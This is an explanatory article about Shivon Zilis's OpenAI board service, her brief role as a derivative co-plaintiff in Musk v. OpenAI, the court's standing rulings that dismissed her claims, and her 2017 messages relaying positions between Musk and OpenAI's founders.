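# Shivon Zilis as Co-Plaintiff in Musk v. OpenAI and Her Role Between Musk and OpenAI

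## Who is Shivon Zilis, and what did she do at OpenAI?

Shivon Zilis is a Canadian technology executive and venture investor. She began advising OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in 2016 and sat on the board of its nonprofit parent until March 2023. For most of that time she also worked for Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it. She joined his federal suit as a plaintiff in November 2024, dropped her claims before the trial, and testified in May 2026 as a key witness for both sides.

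### OpenAI, Musk and the lawsuits

OpenAI began as a charity. Its founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and announced it three days later, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs of the board and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. Ilya Sutskever, who came from Google, became chief scientist. The certificate of incorporation barred any director, officer, member or other private person from benefiting from its income or assets.

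Musk supplied most of the early money. The *Verified First Amended Complaint*, written by his lawyers (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2024), puts his cash gifts at more than $44 million up to September 2020, including over $15 million in 2016 and nearly $20 million in 2017. By the time of the trial, the figure in dispute was $38 million, according to *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Musk also paid the rent on OpenAI's offices.

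The founders fell out over how to pay for computing power. In August and September 2017 they discussed options including a for-profit company and a takeover by Tesla, Musk's car maker. They agreed on none of them, and Musk left the board on 21 February 2018. On 11 March 2019 Altman and Brockman launched OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company controlled by the nonprofit's board. Its investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the announcement five days earlier, and Musk replied by demanding that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

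Musk first sued almost five years later, in a California state court in February 2024. He withdrew that case in the middle of the year and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August 2024. He mainly alleged that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a charity and then used its assets for private gain. OpenAI denied this and said that Musk had left in 2018 because the other founders would not give him full control, and that he now owned a competitor, xAI. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

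### Her posts at OpenAI and at Musk's companies

After Yale and a first job at IBM, Zilis became a founding partner of Bloomberg Beta, a venture capital fund financed by the financial-data company Bloomberg L.P., and worked there from 2012 to 2018. In OpenAI's early days, Brockman offered her the job of chief operating officer. According to the Bay Area outlet Local News Matters, she told the court that the job made little sense at an organisation with no products yet, and that she had offered instead to advise it for ten hours a week without pay. She started in 2016 and met Musk through OpenAI that year.

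By 2017 she was working for him too. She spent two years as a project director for Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system and its chip design team, and she became director of operations and special projects at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company. She was still an executive there when Hinchliffe (2026), in *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*, wrote about her during the trial. Accounts differ on a third company. Local News Matters has SpaceX, while a CNN report by Hadas Gold, which Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, carried, has xAI. (SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026, which may explain the difference.)

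Her exact title is also unclear. On the stand, Musk called her a senior adviser and "chief of staff", but Zilis rejected the latter title. The Verge's *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability* quotes her as saying that she worked from 2017 on his "entire AI portfolio: Tesla, Neuralink, and OpenAI".

OpenAI, a charity with its own board, is an odd entry in that list. In 2017 the wording was loose but understandable, since Musk co-chaired OpenAI and provided most of its funding. After February 2018 he held no office there, but Zilis went on advising OpenAI while she worked for him. Everyone at OpenAI must have known this. The founders relied on her as a go-between because she saw Musk often enough to judge when he would listen. The overlap grew more serious when she became a director, because a director owes loyalty to the corporation, and she kept her post at Neuralink for her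 whole term.

### When her board term began

The start date of that term is unclear. Musk's lawyers wrote in the first amended complaint, filed in federal court on 14 November 2024, that Zilis was a member of OpenAI, Inc. from 11 March 2019 until she resigned on 23 March 2023. In nonprofit law, a member is a person with voting rights over the corporation. The lawyers read OpenAI's bylaws as making every director a member, so their dates imply a board term of about four years.

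But they also described the board year by year, and Zilis first appears in 2020. For 2019 they named Sue Yoon, a former venture capitalist now at Google, as the person "serving in what would become Zilis' spot on the Board". The two statements can both be true only if Yoon gave up the seat before 11 March 2019, and it would then be strange to name her as its holder for 2019.

Most of the other evidence favours 2020. Local News Matters, Luciano-Adams and Hinchliffe all reported from the trial that Zilis served on the board from 2020 to 2023. OpenAI's tax return for 2020, which Siviq reproduces, lists her as a director, so she had joined by the end of that year.

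The March 2019 date probably comes from OpenAI's website. OpenAI launched its for-profit arm on that date, and the version of the announcement now online lists Zilis among the outside directors but not Yoon. A footnote mark follows the list, so OpenAI may have changed a name after publication. If it did, it did not update the whole list, because Sutskever is still on it and Musk's lawyers leave him off the 2020 board. The better-supported year is 2020, although this evidence doesn't rule out an earlier start. The lawyers may have taken their date from a page that OpenAI had edited.

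According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI began moving its intellectual property into the new company in 2019, and on 22 July 2019 it gave Microsoft the exclusive right to supply its computing power. A director who joined in 2020 had no vote on the Microsoft agreement or the first of those transfers, which weakens the claim that Zilis was a board member when the disputed transactions took place.

### Votes, concerns and resignation

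Altman invited Zilis to join the board. She testified that she accepted because few people wanted to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses human abilities) for the benefit of humanity.

Her most consequential votes were to approve multibillion-dollar deals with Microsoft in 2021 and 2023. Under the 2023 agreement, Microsoft invested $10 billion and gained wider rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. Musk told the court that this was when the other founders "stole the charity". OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy made sure the jury heard that Zilis had voted for the deal at the centre of the suit she later joined.

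Zilis said she had changed her mind. She pointed to Musk's criticism of the investment and to the events of November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, helped to bring him back within days. After that, she said, the nonprofit's safeguards seemed to have been "ripped out or lost [their] teeth". This sequence is plausible, since she had left the board almost eight months before Altman's dismissal and could not have weighed it when she voted. Her objection to the Microsoft deal, as she described it, therefore came largely from hindsight and from Musk's criticism.

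Zilis's complaints about Altman date from her time as a director. She testified that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without first telling the board. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who joined the board in 2021 and voted to dismiss Altman, testified similarly by video: "I was used to the board not being informed about things." Toner didn't have ties to Musk like Zilis's, so her testimony makes this complaint considerably more credible.

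Zilis's other example was a proposal to buy large amounts of electricity from Helion Energy, a company trying to generate power by nuclear fusion. Altman and Brockman both had a financial interest in Helion, which they disclosed to the board, and they did not vote. Zilis found the proposal "super out of left field", a large bet on a technology that nobody had yet shown to work at scale, and said the discussion lacked candour and substance. In his testimony, Brockman described the deal as a non-binding roadmap for later agreements. On these facts, the two men followed the usual procedure for a conflict of interest, and her remaining criticism is mostly about business judgment and how openly they argued for the plan.

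Zilis left OpenAI on 23 March 2023 because Musk's plans for a rival AI company had become known, not because of her view of Altman's candour. By February, Altman had found out that Musk was planning the company and recruiting from OpenAI, according to a Washington Post report that Sarkariforms reposted. Zilis texted a friend that month that she had to resign because word of the project had got out. She wrote that "there is nothing to be done" when the father of her children was setting up a competitor that would hire away OpenAI's staff.

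Musk's lawyers had given a different reason. In the first amended complaint, they linked Musk's and Zilis's loss of membership to "their attempts to address the harms" done to the nonprofit. In her case, that is hard to reconcile with the texts she wrote to a friend at the time, in which she gave Musk's new company as the reason.

### What OpenAI's leaders knew of her ties to Musk

Altman and Brockman knew from the start that Zilis worked for Musk, but for some time they did not know that he was the father of the twins she had in November 2021, while she was a director. She had signed a confidentiality agreement with Musk, and according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'Mole' or Mother of Four?*, she gave that as her reason for not telling Altman.

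She told him in July 2022, after Business Insider told her it was about to publish the story. By her account, she also told Brockman then, but he testified that he had learned of Musk's paternity from the press. Either way, for about eight months the board did not know that one of its directors had a close family tie to a departed co-founder.

Brockman testified that other directors then wanted to remove her from the board, but that he and Altman voted to keep her because they trusted her to keep the conflict over Musk "under control". He had been friends with her for years. She had told him that the twins were conceived by IVF and that her relationship with Musk was "entirely platonic". According to Gold's report for CNN, the board let her stay because of that assurance. On the stand, Zilis acknowledged a romantic "one-off" with Musk around the time they met. Brockman said he had not known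 of a personal relationship until later.

Altman's and Brockman's votes would not have been enough on their own. The board had nine members in 2022 by the plaintiffs' count, so if the directors held a formal vote, others must have sided with the two men or chosen not to press the issue. It probably helped that Musk had not yet started xAI. Zilis testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk once she was a director, though OpenAI's lawyers argued from her messages that she had long been his source inside the company.

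All this is hard to reconcile with how Musk's lawyers described her. Toberoff and Parkkinen sorted the 2022 board into three full-time OpenAI employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever), three technology investors and entrepreneurs whose interests they considered aligned with Altman's, and Zilis, Toner and Tasha McCauley, "the only truly independent directors". They meant independent of Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. The description has some merit in that narrow sense, since Zilis had no job at OpenAI and no reported stake in the companies that Altman backed. But she was a friend of Altman and Brockman and owed her seat partly to their votes. She may also have been paid by the OpenAI group. The 2021 tax return, as ProPublica presents it, shows $100,000 beside her name, apparently from a related organisation, while five of the other six outside directors received nothing.

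Zilis's ties to Musk are a larger problem for the claim that she was independent. The passage that calls her independent doesn't mention her job at Neuralink or her children with him. Yet the same lawyers called it "generous" to count Holden Karnofsky, a charity executive on the 2021 board, as independent, because his wife and her brother were founding Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Karnofsky had raised that conflict himself when he resigned. By that standard, Zilis does not qualify as independent either, because she had children with the founder of another competitor and worked for one of his companies.

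## Why did Musk's lawyers add her as a plaintiff?

Musk's lawyers gave no reason in the *Verified First Amended Complaint* for adding Zilis, but their legal theory suggests one. They wanted to sue on OpenAI, Inc.'s behalf over deals it made from 2019 to 2023, and on that theory the plaintiff had to have been on the board when each deal took place. Musk had left the board in February 2018, but Zilis was a director for most or all of those four years.

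### The three claims she joined

In the original *Complaint* of August 2024, Musk sued alone and only as an individual. Claims Journal's *Musk Escalates Altman Legal Feud, Casting OpenAI as Monopolist* (2024) counted 26 claims in 107 pages in the new version, up from 15 claims in 83 pages. Musk brings all 26. xAI joins him on 13, most of them about competition, and Zilis joins him on three, numbered XXII to XXIV. Her three are derivative claims, which someone else brings on behalf of the corporation they belong to, here OpenAI, Inc. The corporation receives any recovery.

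In count XXII, the plaintiffs accused Altman and Brockman of breaching their fiduciary duty, the duty of directors to act in good faith and with reasonable care for the corporation. In count XXIII, they accused both men of self-dealing, meaning that the two had involved the charity in deals in which they had a material financial interest. The lawyers' examples were OpenAI's own for-profit companies and a contract with the payments firm Stripe. They accused Altman alone over six other ventures, including Reddit, the chip company Rain AI and Helion. In count XXIV, they accused Microsoft and the for-profit companies of helping the two men breach their duties.

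Zilis asked for no damages for herself. The lawyers sought compensation, a full accounting and the cancellation of contracts that conflicted with the charity's purpose, all for the benefit of OpenAI, Inc. Her declaration covers only the three derivative counts, while Musk declared under penalty of perjury that the facts in the whole complaint were true to the best of his knowledge.

### Why the lawyers needed a member

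Donors have little power over a charity once they have given it money. A month before the amendment, Brian Quinn, a professor of corporate law at Boston College, told Fortune (2024) that "all those cases fail" when donors sue to get a gift back or to change its use. A charity has no shareholders who could lose money, so the law mostly leaves suing charities to state attorneys general.

In a business corporation, shareholders can bring a derivative claim if the directors will not act. In a nonprofit, the closest equivalent to a shareholder is a member. Toberoff and Parkkinen therefore tried to show that Musk and Zilis had been members of OpenAI, Inc. and so had standing, the legal right to bring these claims.

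Musk's lawyers first had to show that California law applied, because they relied on California statutes and OpenAI, Inc. is a Delaware corporation. Courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs. The lawyers argued that OpenAI had no meaningful relationship with Delaware, and that California's Attorney General in practice applies California law to out-of-state nonprofits that do business in California. They said Delaware law mattered only for the validity of OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and bylaws.

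Membership was harder to establish, because under the certificate the corporation "shall not have any members". The lawyers relied on the bylaws instead. They read Article II as making every director a member, and Article III as giving members the vote on electing directors, disposing of substantially all the assets, merging, dissolving and changing the bylaws. They argued that the bylaws provide no other way to elect directors, so somebody must hold these powers. That is a reasonable point about how OpenAI worked, but a certificate normally overrides a bylaw that contradicts it. The lawyers answered that the no-members clause itself conflicted with Delaware law on charities, but they cited no statute or case for this.

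Musk's lawyers may also have been working from an old version of the bylaws. Elsewhere in the complaint, they noted that the latest public version capped the board at seven, although OpenAI often had nine directors, and they took this as a sign that OpenAI ignored its own rules. OpenAI may instead have amended the bylaws without publishing the new version, in which case the membership clause may have changed too.

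The lawyers next relied on section 5710(b) of the California Corporations Code. As they used it, a member can sue on a nonprofit's behalf over any transaction that took place at least partly during their membership. For the self-dealing claim, they added section 5233(c)(1), which lets a member sue only if the Attorney General is also a party. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had not agreed to join as a plaintiff, so the lawyers named him as a defendant, although nobody accused him of wrongdoing.

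Musk's lawyers also claimed, in case the membership argument failed, that Musk and Zilis each had a "special interest" in OpenAI, meaning a connection close enough to let a private person sue over a charity's conduct. Musk had a much better case for this than Zilis because he was a co-founder and the main early donor. His lawyers also argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use them for the purpose for which he gave them. For Zilis, they could cite only her past roles, calling her an "early director" in one place and an early adviser who was "later a director" in another. If such service were enough, almost any former director or adviser could sue OpenAI.

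A derivative plaintiff also normally has to ask the board to act before going to court, because the claim belongs to the corporation. The lawyers argued that asking would have been futile because people aligned with Altman and Brockman controlled the board, a situation known as adverse domination. They made an exception only for the period from 13 July to 21 November 2023, when a smaller board was independent enough to dismiss Altman.

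By the lawyers' own count, Altman's side held only a narrow majority of the board for half of Zilis's term, with four of the seven directors in 2020 and five of the nine in 2021. Both counts include Adam D'Angelo, a technology chief executive who later voted to dismiss Altman. If D'Angelo counts as independent, Altman's side had no majority in either year. However, courts usually judge the excuse by the board in office when the suit begins, and the lawyers alleged that Altman had handpicked the 2024 board.

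### What her dates added

Zilis was useful as a plaintiff because of the rule about membership at the time of a deal. Musk was a member from OpenAI's founding to 21 February 2018. According to the lawyers, Zilis was a member from 11 March 2019 to 23 March 2023. The table compares these periods with the main events that Toberoff and Parkkinen alleged.

| Date | Alleged event | Which plaintiff was a member? |
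|---|---|---|
| By 11 February 2018 | Agreement between Altman and Brockman to find a way of selling equity | Musk |
| 25 March 2018 | Altman's proposal for equity with a "fixed maximum return" | Neither |
| 19 September 2018 | Formation of the company that became OpenAI LP | Neither |
| 11 March 2019 | Launch of OpenAI LP as a capped-profit company | Zilis |
| 22 July 2019 | Microsoft's exclusive right to supply computing power | Zilis |
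| 22 September 2020 | Exclusive licence of OpenAI's technology to Microsoft | Zilis |
| 2021 and 23 January 2023 | Extensions of the 2019 Microsoft agreement | Zilis |
| By 15 March 2023 | Choice of Stripe to process payments | Zilis |
| November 2023 | Altman's return and the replacement of most of the board | Neither |
| May 2024 | Deal to license Reddit's content | Neither |
| October 2024 | Pressure on investors not to fund OpenAI's rivals | Neither |

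Musk was a member only during the first of these events, the agreement, and the evidence for it was weak. His lawyers alleged it "on information and belief" and cited no document that recorded it. To connect Musk to the later deals, they treated the for-profit companies as the product of that agreement, so part of the transaction took place while he was a member. If they had been confident that a court would accept this, Musk could have brought the derivative claims alone. Adding Zilis gave them a plaintiff for 2019 to 2023 even if the court rejected the idea of one continuous transaction.

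Two periods still fall outside both memberships. The first runs from February 2018 to March 2019 and includes the formation of OpenAI LP. The second began when Zilis resigned, almost 20 months before the lawyers filed. This later gap is awkward for them because they said the new complaint was prompted by three developments that had happened or intensified since August 2024, long after Zilis had left: OpenAI's conversion to a fully for-profit company, the pressure on investors and worsening safety practices. The derivative claims could cover these developments only if they were part of some earlier transaction.

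If Zilis joined the board only in 2020, the table's first two entries for her also no longer apply. But in her sworn declaration, she said her membership began "on or about March 11, 2019".

The lawyers could have had other reasons for adding her. Her September 2017 email relaying Altman's assurance that he supported the nonprofit was already evidence for Musk's fraud claim, but she could have testified about it without becoming a plaintiff. She may also have seemed more suitable than Musk to sue for OpenAI's benefit. Musk and xAI were asking for triple damages from OpenAI, a claim Zilis did not share. The lawyers defined "OpenAI" to include the nonprofit, so Musk was trying to take money from the charity and recover money for it in the same suit.

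Timing remains the better explanation, because the lawyers tied each plaintiff's standing to exact dates. Musk and Zilis also tried to get around the standing problem by asking the Attorney General for relator status, which would have let them sue on the state's behalf. He refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

### The "injured employee" report

Some news outlets gave a different account of her standing. TechCrunch's *Musk's amended lawsuit against OpenAI names Microsoft as defendant* reported that Zilis was suing as an "injured employee" under the California Corporations Code, and that she had repeatedly raised concerns internally about OpenAI's deals. The Tribune repeated the phrase, as did Candid.Technology's *Musk expands OpenAI lawsuit, adds Microsoft, Reid Hoffman*, which credited TechCrunch.

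The phrase seems to have started with TechCrunch, but it is unclear where TechCrunch got it. It does not appear in the complaint's standing paragraphs or in the three counts that Zilis joined, where the lawyers relied on membership and special interest. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also listed her only as a derivative plaintiff when it later ruled on Musk's request for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops conduct while a case continues. The closest wording in the complaint is a remark that she had been "working at OpenAI, Inc. since 2016", which refers to the advisory work she had offered to do unpaid.

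The part about internal concerns has only slight support in the *Verified First Amended Complaint*. The lawyers wrote that "Musk and/or Zilis" had brought their concerns to the board by phone, in person, by email and on social media, which would be true even if only Musk had done so. They gave no date or subject for any concern Zilis raised, and the only email of hers they quoted was the reassuring one she sent Musk in 2017. They also listed Helion among Altman's conflicts of interest without mentioning the doubts about it that she later described in court.

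### A former member suing over her own board's deals

Even if Zilis had once been a member, she no longer was when she sued. In the headings of the three counts, the lawyers described her and Musk as suing "derivatively as members of OpenAI, Inc.", but in the standing paragraphs they conceded that both were "no longer members". Their argument from section 5710(b) was about membership at the time of a deal. Shareholders who bring derivative claims generally must also still own shares when they sue.

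This is probably why the lawyers tied the loss of membership to the plaintiffs' efforts to address the harm to OpenAI. The argument has some logic, since directors could otherwise block a suit by forcing out the member who was about to bring it. But Zilis resigned because of Musk's plans for a competitor, not because anyone forced her out.

Zilis's role in the board's decisions is a more basic problem. A shareholder who sues over a company's deal usually had no part in approving it. But on the lawyers' theory, OpenAI's members were its directors, so anyone who was a member at the time of a deal could vote on it. The board seat that gave Zilis standing therefore made her partly responsible for what the board approved. She had voted for the Microsoft deals of 2021 and 2023, and she had owed the same duty of care that she accused Altman and Brockman of breaching.

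The lawyers said that Altman and Brockman had hidden their activities, and that Zilis therefore could not discover the full extent of the misconduct until recently. This could be true of Altman's private investments, which another director might not have known about. It is much less convincing for the Microsoft deals, because she had voted on them. The lawyers did not identify any term of those deals that Altman or Brockman had concealed from her, and they did not claim that she had voted against either deal.

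## How did OpenAI and the court answer her claims?

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard the case in Oakland, dismissed all three of Zilis's claims within six months. Zilis had left OpenAI before she sued, and the judge held that a former member could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf. The judge did not decide whether Zilis had been a member, or whether Altman and Brockman had breached their duties to the charity. Musk kept a separate claim as a donor, and in April 2026 OpenAI accused him of using it to revive the claims made on the nonprofit's behalf.

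### The request for an injunction

On 29 November 2024, about two weeks after adding Zilis to the suit, Toberoff and Parkkinen (2024) asked the court for four orders against OpenAI in *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*. Zilis joined only one request, in which she and Musk sought to stop OpenAI, Inc. from doing business with any company in which a defendant had a material financial interest.

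This request rested on count XXIII, the self-dealing claim. The lawyers said Zilis was on the board when OpenAI formed some of its for-profit companies and when it dealt with Stripe and the device maker Humane. For a $51 million chip deal with Rain AI in 2019, they wrote only that discovery might show she was a director at the time. That caution is a little odd if she joined on 11 March 2019, as they claimed, because only a deal made in the first ten weeks of the year would have come before her term. They also said, as the complaint had not, that Zilis had told board members about her concerns over product safety and the Helion deal.

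The plaintiffs' lawyers had the harder task of explaining how two people who had left OpenAI could sue on its behalf. They began with section 5710(b), which requires a plaintiff to have been a member at the time of the disputed deal. They pointed to its past tense ("was a member") and to its use of "any member" rather than "a current member". But the section covers actions brought "by any member of such corporation", so the more natural reading is that the plaintiff must be a member when suing as well as at the time of the deal.

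The lawyers also relied on *Turner v. Victoria*, a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court. It allows a nonprofit director who has started a derivative suit to continue it after leaving the board. Zilis had left long before she sued, so that rule did not cover her. The lawyers therefore cited the court's discussion of the Restatement of Charitable Nonprofit Organizations, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under the Restatement, a former board member can sue if she left "for reasons related to that member's attempt to address the alleged harm".

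The lawyers then undercut this argument by writing that Musk and Zilis "ended their service to avoid precisely the kinds of conflicts Altman has pursued". A director who resigns to avoid her own conflict of interest is not leaving because she tried to fix the charity's problems. This explanation is closer to Zilis's texts about Musk's new company than the complaint's is, but it fits the Restatement's exception less well.

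OpenAI opposed the whole motion on 13 December, calling it "just another evidence-free effort to harass a competitor" (Berg, 2024, *OpenAI Slams Musk's 'Evidence-Free' Bid To Block For-Profit*). It also moved to dismiss the claims. In February 2025 it gave the judge, as new evidence, a letter in which Musk and a group of buyers offered about $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. OpenAI said the offer contradicted Musk's argument that the charity's assets should stay where they were. The plaintiffs called it irrelevant. The judge did not need the letter to reach her decision, but she remarked that it weakened the claim of irreparable harm. The offer was also awkward for the derivative claims, because Musk was trying to buy the assets of the charity on whose behalf he was suing.

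### Why former members could not sue

Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction on 4 March 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) deals with self-dealing in about a page, most of it on section 5233(c) of the California Corporations Code. That section lists who may sue over self-dealing at a nonprofit. The Attorney General can always do so. If he is a party, the following can sue too:

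- the corporation, or a member acting in its name under section 5710
- a director
- an officer
- a person to whom the Attorney General has granted relator status.

Musk and Zilis were neither directors nor officers, and the Attorney General had not yet answered their request for relator status, so their standing depended on membership. The judge wrote that the plaintiffs had spent "considerable paper" on section 5710, but that they "are not currently members of OpenAI" and that past membership was "insufficient as a matter of law". She dismissed count XXIII in the same order and said she needed no further briefing on it.

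Employees are not on the list, so the "injured employee" theory that TechCrunch reported would not have helped Zilis here. The judge described her as "a former employee" when summarising the complaint, but gave this no legal weight.

The ruling made Zilis's dates on the board irrelevant because the judge asked who was a member when the suit began, and on that test Zilis was in no better position than Musk. She would have had a much stronger position if she had sued before resigning in March 2023, because a sitting director could sue over self-dealing without proving that OpenAI had members, provided the Attorney General was a party. *Turner* would then have given her a good argument for continuing the suit after she left the board.

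The judge left several of the plaintiffs' arguments unanswered. She applied California's statute without discussing whether Delaware law should govern. The lawyers had cited *American Center for Education v. Cavnar*, a 1978 California decision that applied the state's law to a charity run from California but incorporated elsewhere. In the part on self-dealing, she did not mention *Turner*, the Restatement or the theory that Zilis had a special interest in OpenAI. The judge wrote only that Musk and Zilis "may have been members at one point" and did not settle the conflict between OpenAI's bylaws and its certificate. Her conclusion fits the wording of the statute, but the Restatement argument deserved an answer because that exception exists for former board members.

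### Why Musk could still sue as a donor

In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers let Musk continue with count XX, his claim that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Musk brought this claim on his own behalf, arguing that he had donated on the understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and that he could enforce the terms of his gifts.

The relevant statute, section 5142(a), lets people with certain interests in a charitable trust's assets sue over a breach. The judge noted that Musk had not been directly affiliated with OpenAI for several years, so any standing had to come from an interest in its assets. She accepted him as a settlor, a person who puts property into a trust. The second Restatement of Trusts generally did not let settlors enforce charitable trusts, but the third does, and she followed what she called "the modern trend".

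Musk therefore lost his standing as a member when he left the board, but he still had standing as a donor. Zilis had no similar alternative, because her claims did not rest on any gift of her own.

The judge accepted Musk's standing only "for purposes of this motion" and called it a "toss-up" whether his emails with the other founders had created a trust. Without a trust, he would have no standing, as Fortune (2025) pointed out. The judge offered an early trial on the issue because of the public interest in OpenAI's planned conversion.

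One of the emails she considered was from Zilis, who in August 2017 described to Musk a corporate structure that Altman and Brockman had proposed. Musk called it "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to "go start a company". His lawyers used the exchange as evidence that he had given money only for a nonprofit. OpenAI answered with evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

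### The dismissal of 1 May 2025

After the March order, Zilis still had two claims, counts XXII and XXIV, both about breach of fiduciary duty. OpenAI and Microsoft had each asked the judge to dismiss the complaint. Before ruling, the judge asked both sides which claims should go first and adopted OpenAI's proposal.

Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, dismissed both counts in two sentences, citing her earlier finding that the plaintiffs lacked standing to bring a derivative suit for OpenAI. She also confirmed the earlier dismissal of count XXIII.

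The judge did not allow the plaintiffs to amend any of the three claims. Under her order, a dismissal was final in her court unless she said otherwise, and she allowed amendments only to Musk's claim about good faith in contracts and to the racketeering claims. A rewritten complaint would hardly have helped Zilis, since new allegations could not make her a current member. The Attorney General had also refused relator status in April, which removed the only other way left for her to qualify under section 5233(c).

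The judge explained her reasoning less fully here than in March. Section 5233 covers self-dealing, while counts XXII and XXIV were about fiduciary duty more generally. Extending the March ruling to them makes sense if section 5710 requires current membership for every derivative claim by a member, but she did not say this explicitly. The dismissal in effect rejected the special-interest argument, though she again did not address that argument or Delaware law.

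The judge's rulings on Microsoft depended heavily on whose claim it was. She dismissed count XXIV, in which Musk and Zilis accused Microsoft of helping to breach duties owed to the nonprofit, but allowed count XXI, in which Musk accused it of helping to breach duties owed to him.

### Her removal from the complaint

The plaintiffs had 21 days to file a new version and filed it on the last day, 22 May 2025. *Second Amended Complaint* (Toberoff and Parkkinen, 2025) named only Musk and xAI as plaintiffs, omitted the three derivative counts, and no longer listed Zilis as a client. She had sued only on OpenAI, Inc.'s behalf, so without those counts she was no longer a plaintiff, just over six months after becoming one.

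In a footnote, the plaintiffs' lawyers explained that they were deleting the claims and parties the judge had dismissed, so Zilis did not give up her claims voluntarily. They cited *Lacey v. Maricopa County*, a 2012 federal appeals decision under which plaintiffs do not have to repeat such dismissed claims in a new complaint to keep the right to appeal. Her removal therefore left open a later challenge to the standing rulings.

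### The 2026 dispute over money for the nonprofit

The question of who could recover money for OpenAI, Inc. came up again shortly before the trial. In January 2026, Musk's lawyers had specified one remedy, a payment from the nonprofit to Musk of more than $100 billion in wrongful gains. Their expert, Paul Wazzan, started with the value of the for-profit company and the nonprofit's share of it, then estimated how much of that share came from Musk's contributions.

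On 7 April, Toberoff, Molo and colleagues (2026) changed course, writing in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* that Musk would not seek any remedy for his own benefit. He now wanted Altman, Brockman, Microsoft and others to return their gains to the charity. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, hold OpenAI to its founding commitments and undo its for-profit conversion.

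Three days later, OpenAI's lawyers argued in *OpenAI Defendants' Response to Musk's Amended Notice of Remedies* (Eth, Frentzen and colleagues, 2026) that recovering money for the nonprofit was "the definition of a derivative action", and that the judge had already ruled that Musk could not bring one. They made the same objection to removing Altman from the board, saying that under section 5223 only a director, a minimum number of members or the Attorney General can ask a court to remove a director. They also complained that Musk had changed his case less than three weeks before trial, and that Wazzan had not calculated any gains by Altman or Brockman.

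Musk's lawyers relied on section 5142(a), which lets a plaintiff with standing "otherwise remedy" a breach of charitable trust. This reasonably answered part of the objection. A donor who enforces a charitable trust would normally expect the property to go back to the charity, because he has already given it away. The January plan to take money from the nonprofit and pay it to Musk was harder to reconcile with such a claim.

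But Musk's lawyers also asked for "all profits derived from self-dealing transactions" by Altman and Brockman. OpenAI's objection was much stronger here, because this was much the same recovery sought under count XXIII, which Musk and Zilis had lost because they were no longer members.

Gonzalez Rogers responded to the dispute mainly by postponing the question of remedies. She closed a hearing to the public on 13 April and then indicated that she might split the trial, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026). Neither side objected. She then split it into a liability phase and a remedies phase, with an advisory jury and key financial issues left to her, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*.

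The judge also had "significant reservations" about Musk's promise not to benefit. MLex's *Musk ordered by US judge to file pledge to not benefit* (2026) reports that she ordered him to file a sworn waiver of any award to himself, xAI or a fund he controlled. Swift (2026) reported on 21 April, in *Musk 'irrevocably' commits not to pocket OpenAI, Microsoft disgorgement billions*, that Musk had made that commitment "irrevocably" and moved to drop his two fraud claims. The judge approved the narrower case that Friday. Two claims remained, and Musk was asking for as much as $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Fortune (2026).

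None of these reports mentions a ruling on whether the new remedies were derivative. The waiver settled who could receive the money, but not whether Musk had the right to recover it for the nonprofit. Splitting the trial let the judge leave that question until a jury had considered liability. The remedies phase was due to begin on 18 May. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found that day that Musk had sued too late, and that Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The dismissal left her no remedy to decide.

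## What did her messages and testimony show about her role between Musk and OpenAI?

In 2017 Zilis told OpenAI's founders what Musk wanted and told Musk what they had promised. After he left the board in February 2018, she kept giving him information about OpenAI, with his encouragement. Musk's lawyers used one of her emails to argue that Altman and Brockman had misled him. OpenAI used other messages, one from the same month as that email, to argue that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself and had known about OpenAI's plans for years. The jury answered only questions about timing and found that Musk had sued too late, so it is unclear how much her evidence mattered.

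### The 2017 negotiations

On 13 December 2024, the day it opposed the request for an injunction, OpenAI (2024) published emails and texts from the founders' negotiations. In the earliest exchange with Zilis, on 13 July 2017, she asked Brockman how a meeting with Musk had gone. He replied that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now", and that he and Sutskever agreed. OpenAI cited this to show that Musk and the others favoured a for-profit company by that summer. The message is fairly good evidence because Brockman wrote it on the day of the meeting to someone who worked for Musk, although he was summarising Musk's view and "may not" is tentative.

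On 4 September, Zilis and Brockman texted about Musk's terms, trying to work out how his share of the new company would relate to control of its board. She told Brockman that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60" per cent. OpenAI used this text to show that Musk had demanded majority ownership. The text records only her impression, but Musk himself made a similar demand about control roughly a week later, when he wrote to Sutskever that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected that to change quickly.

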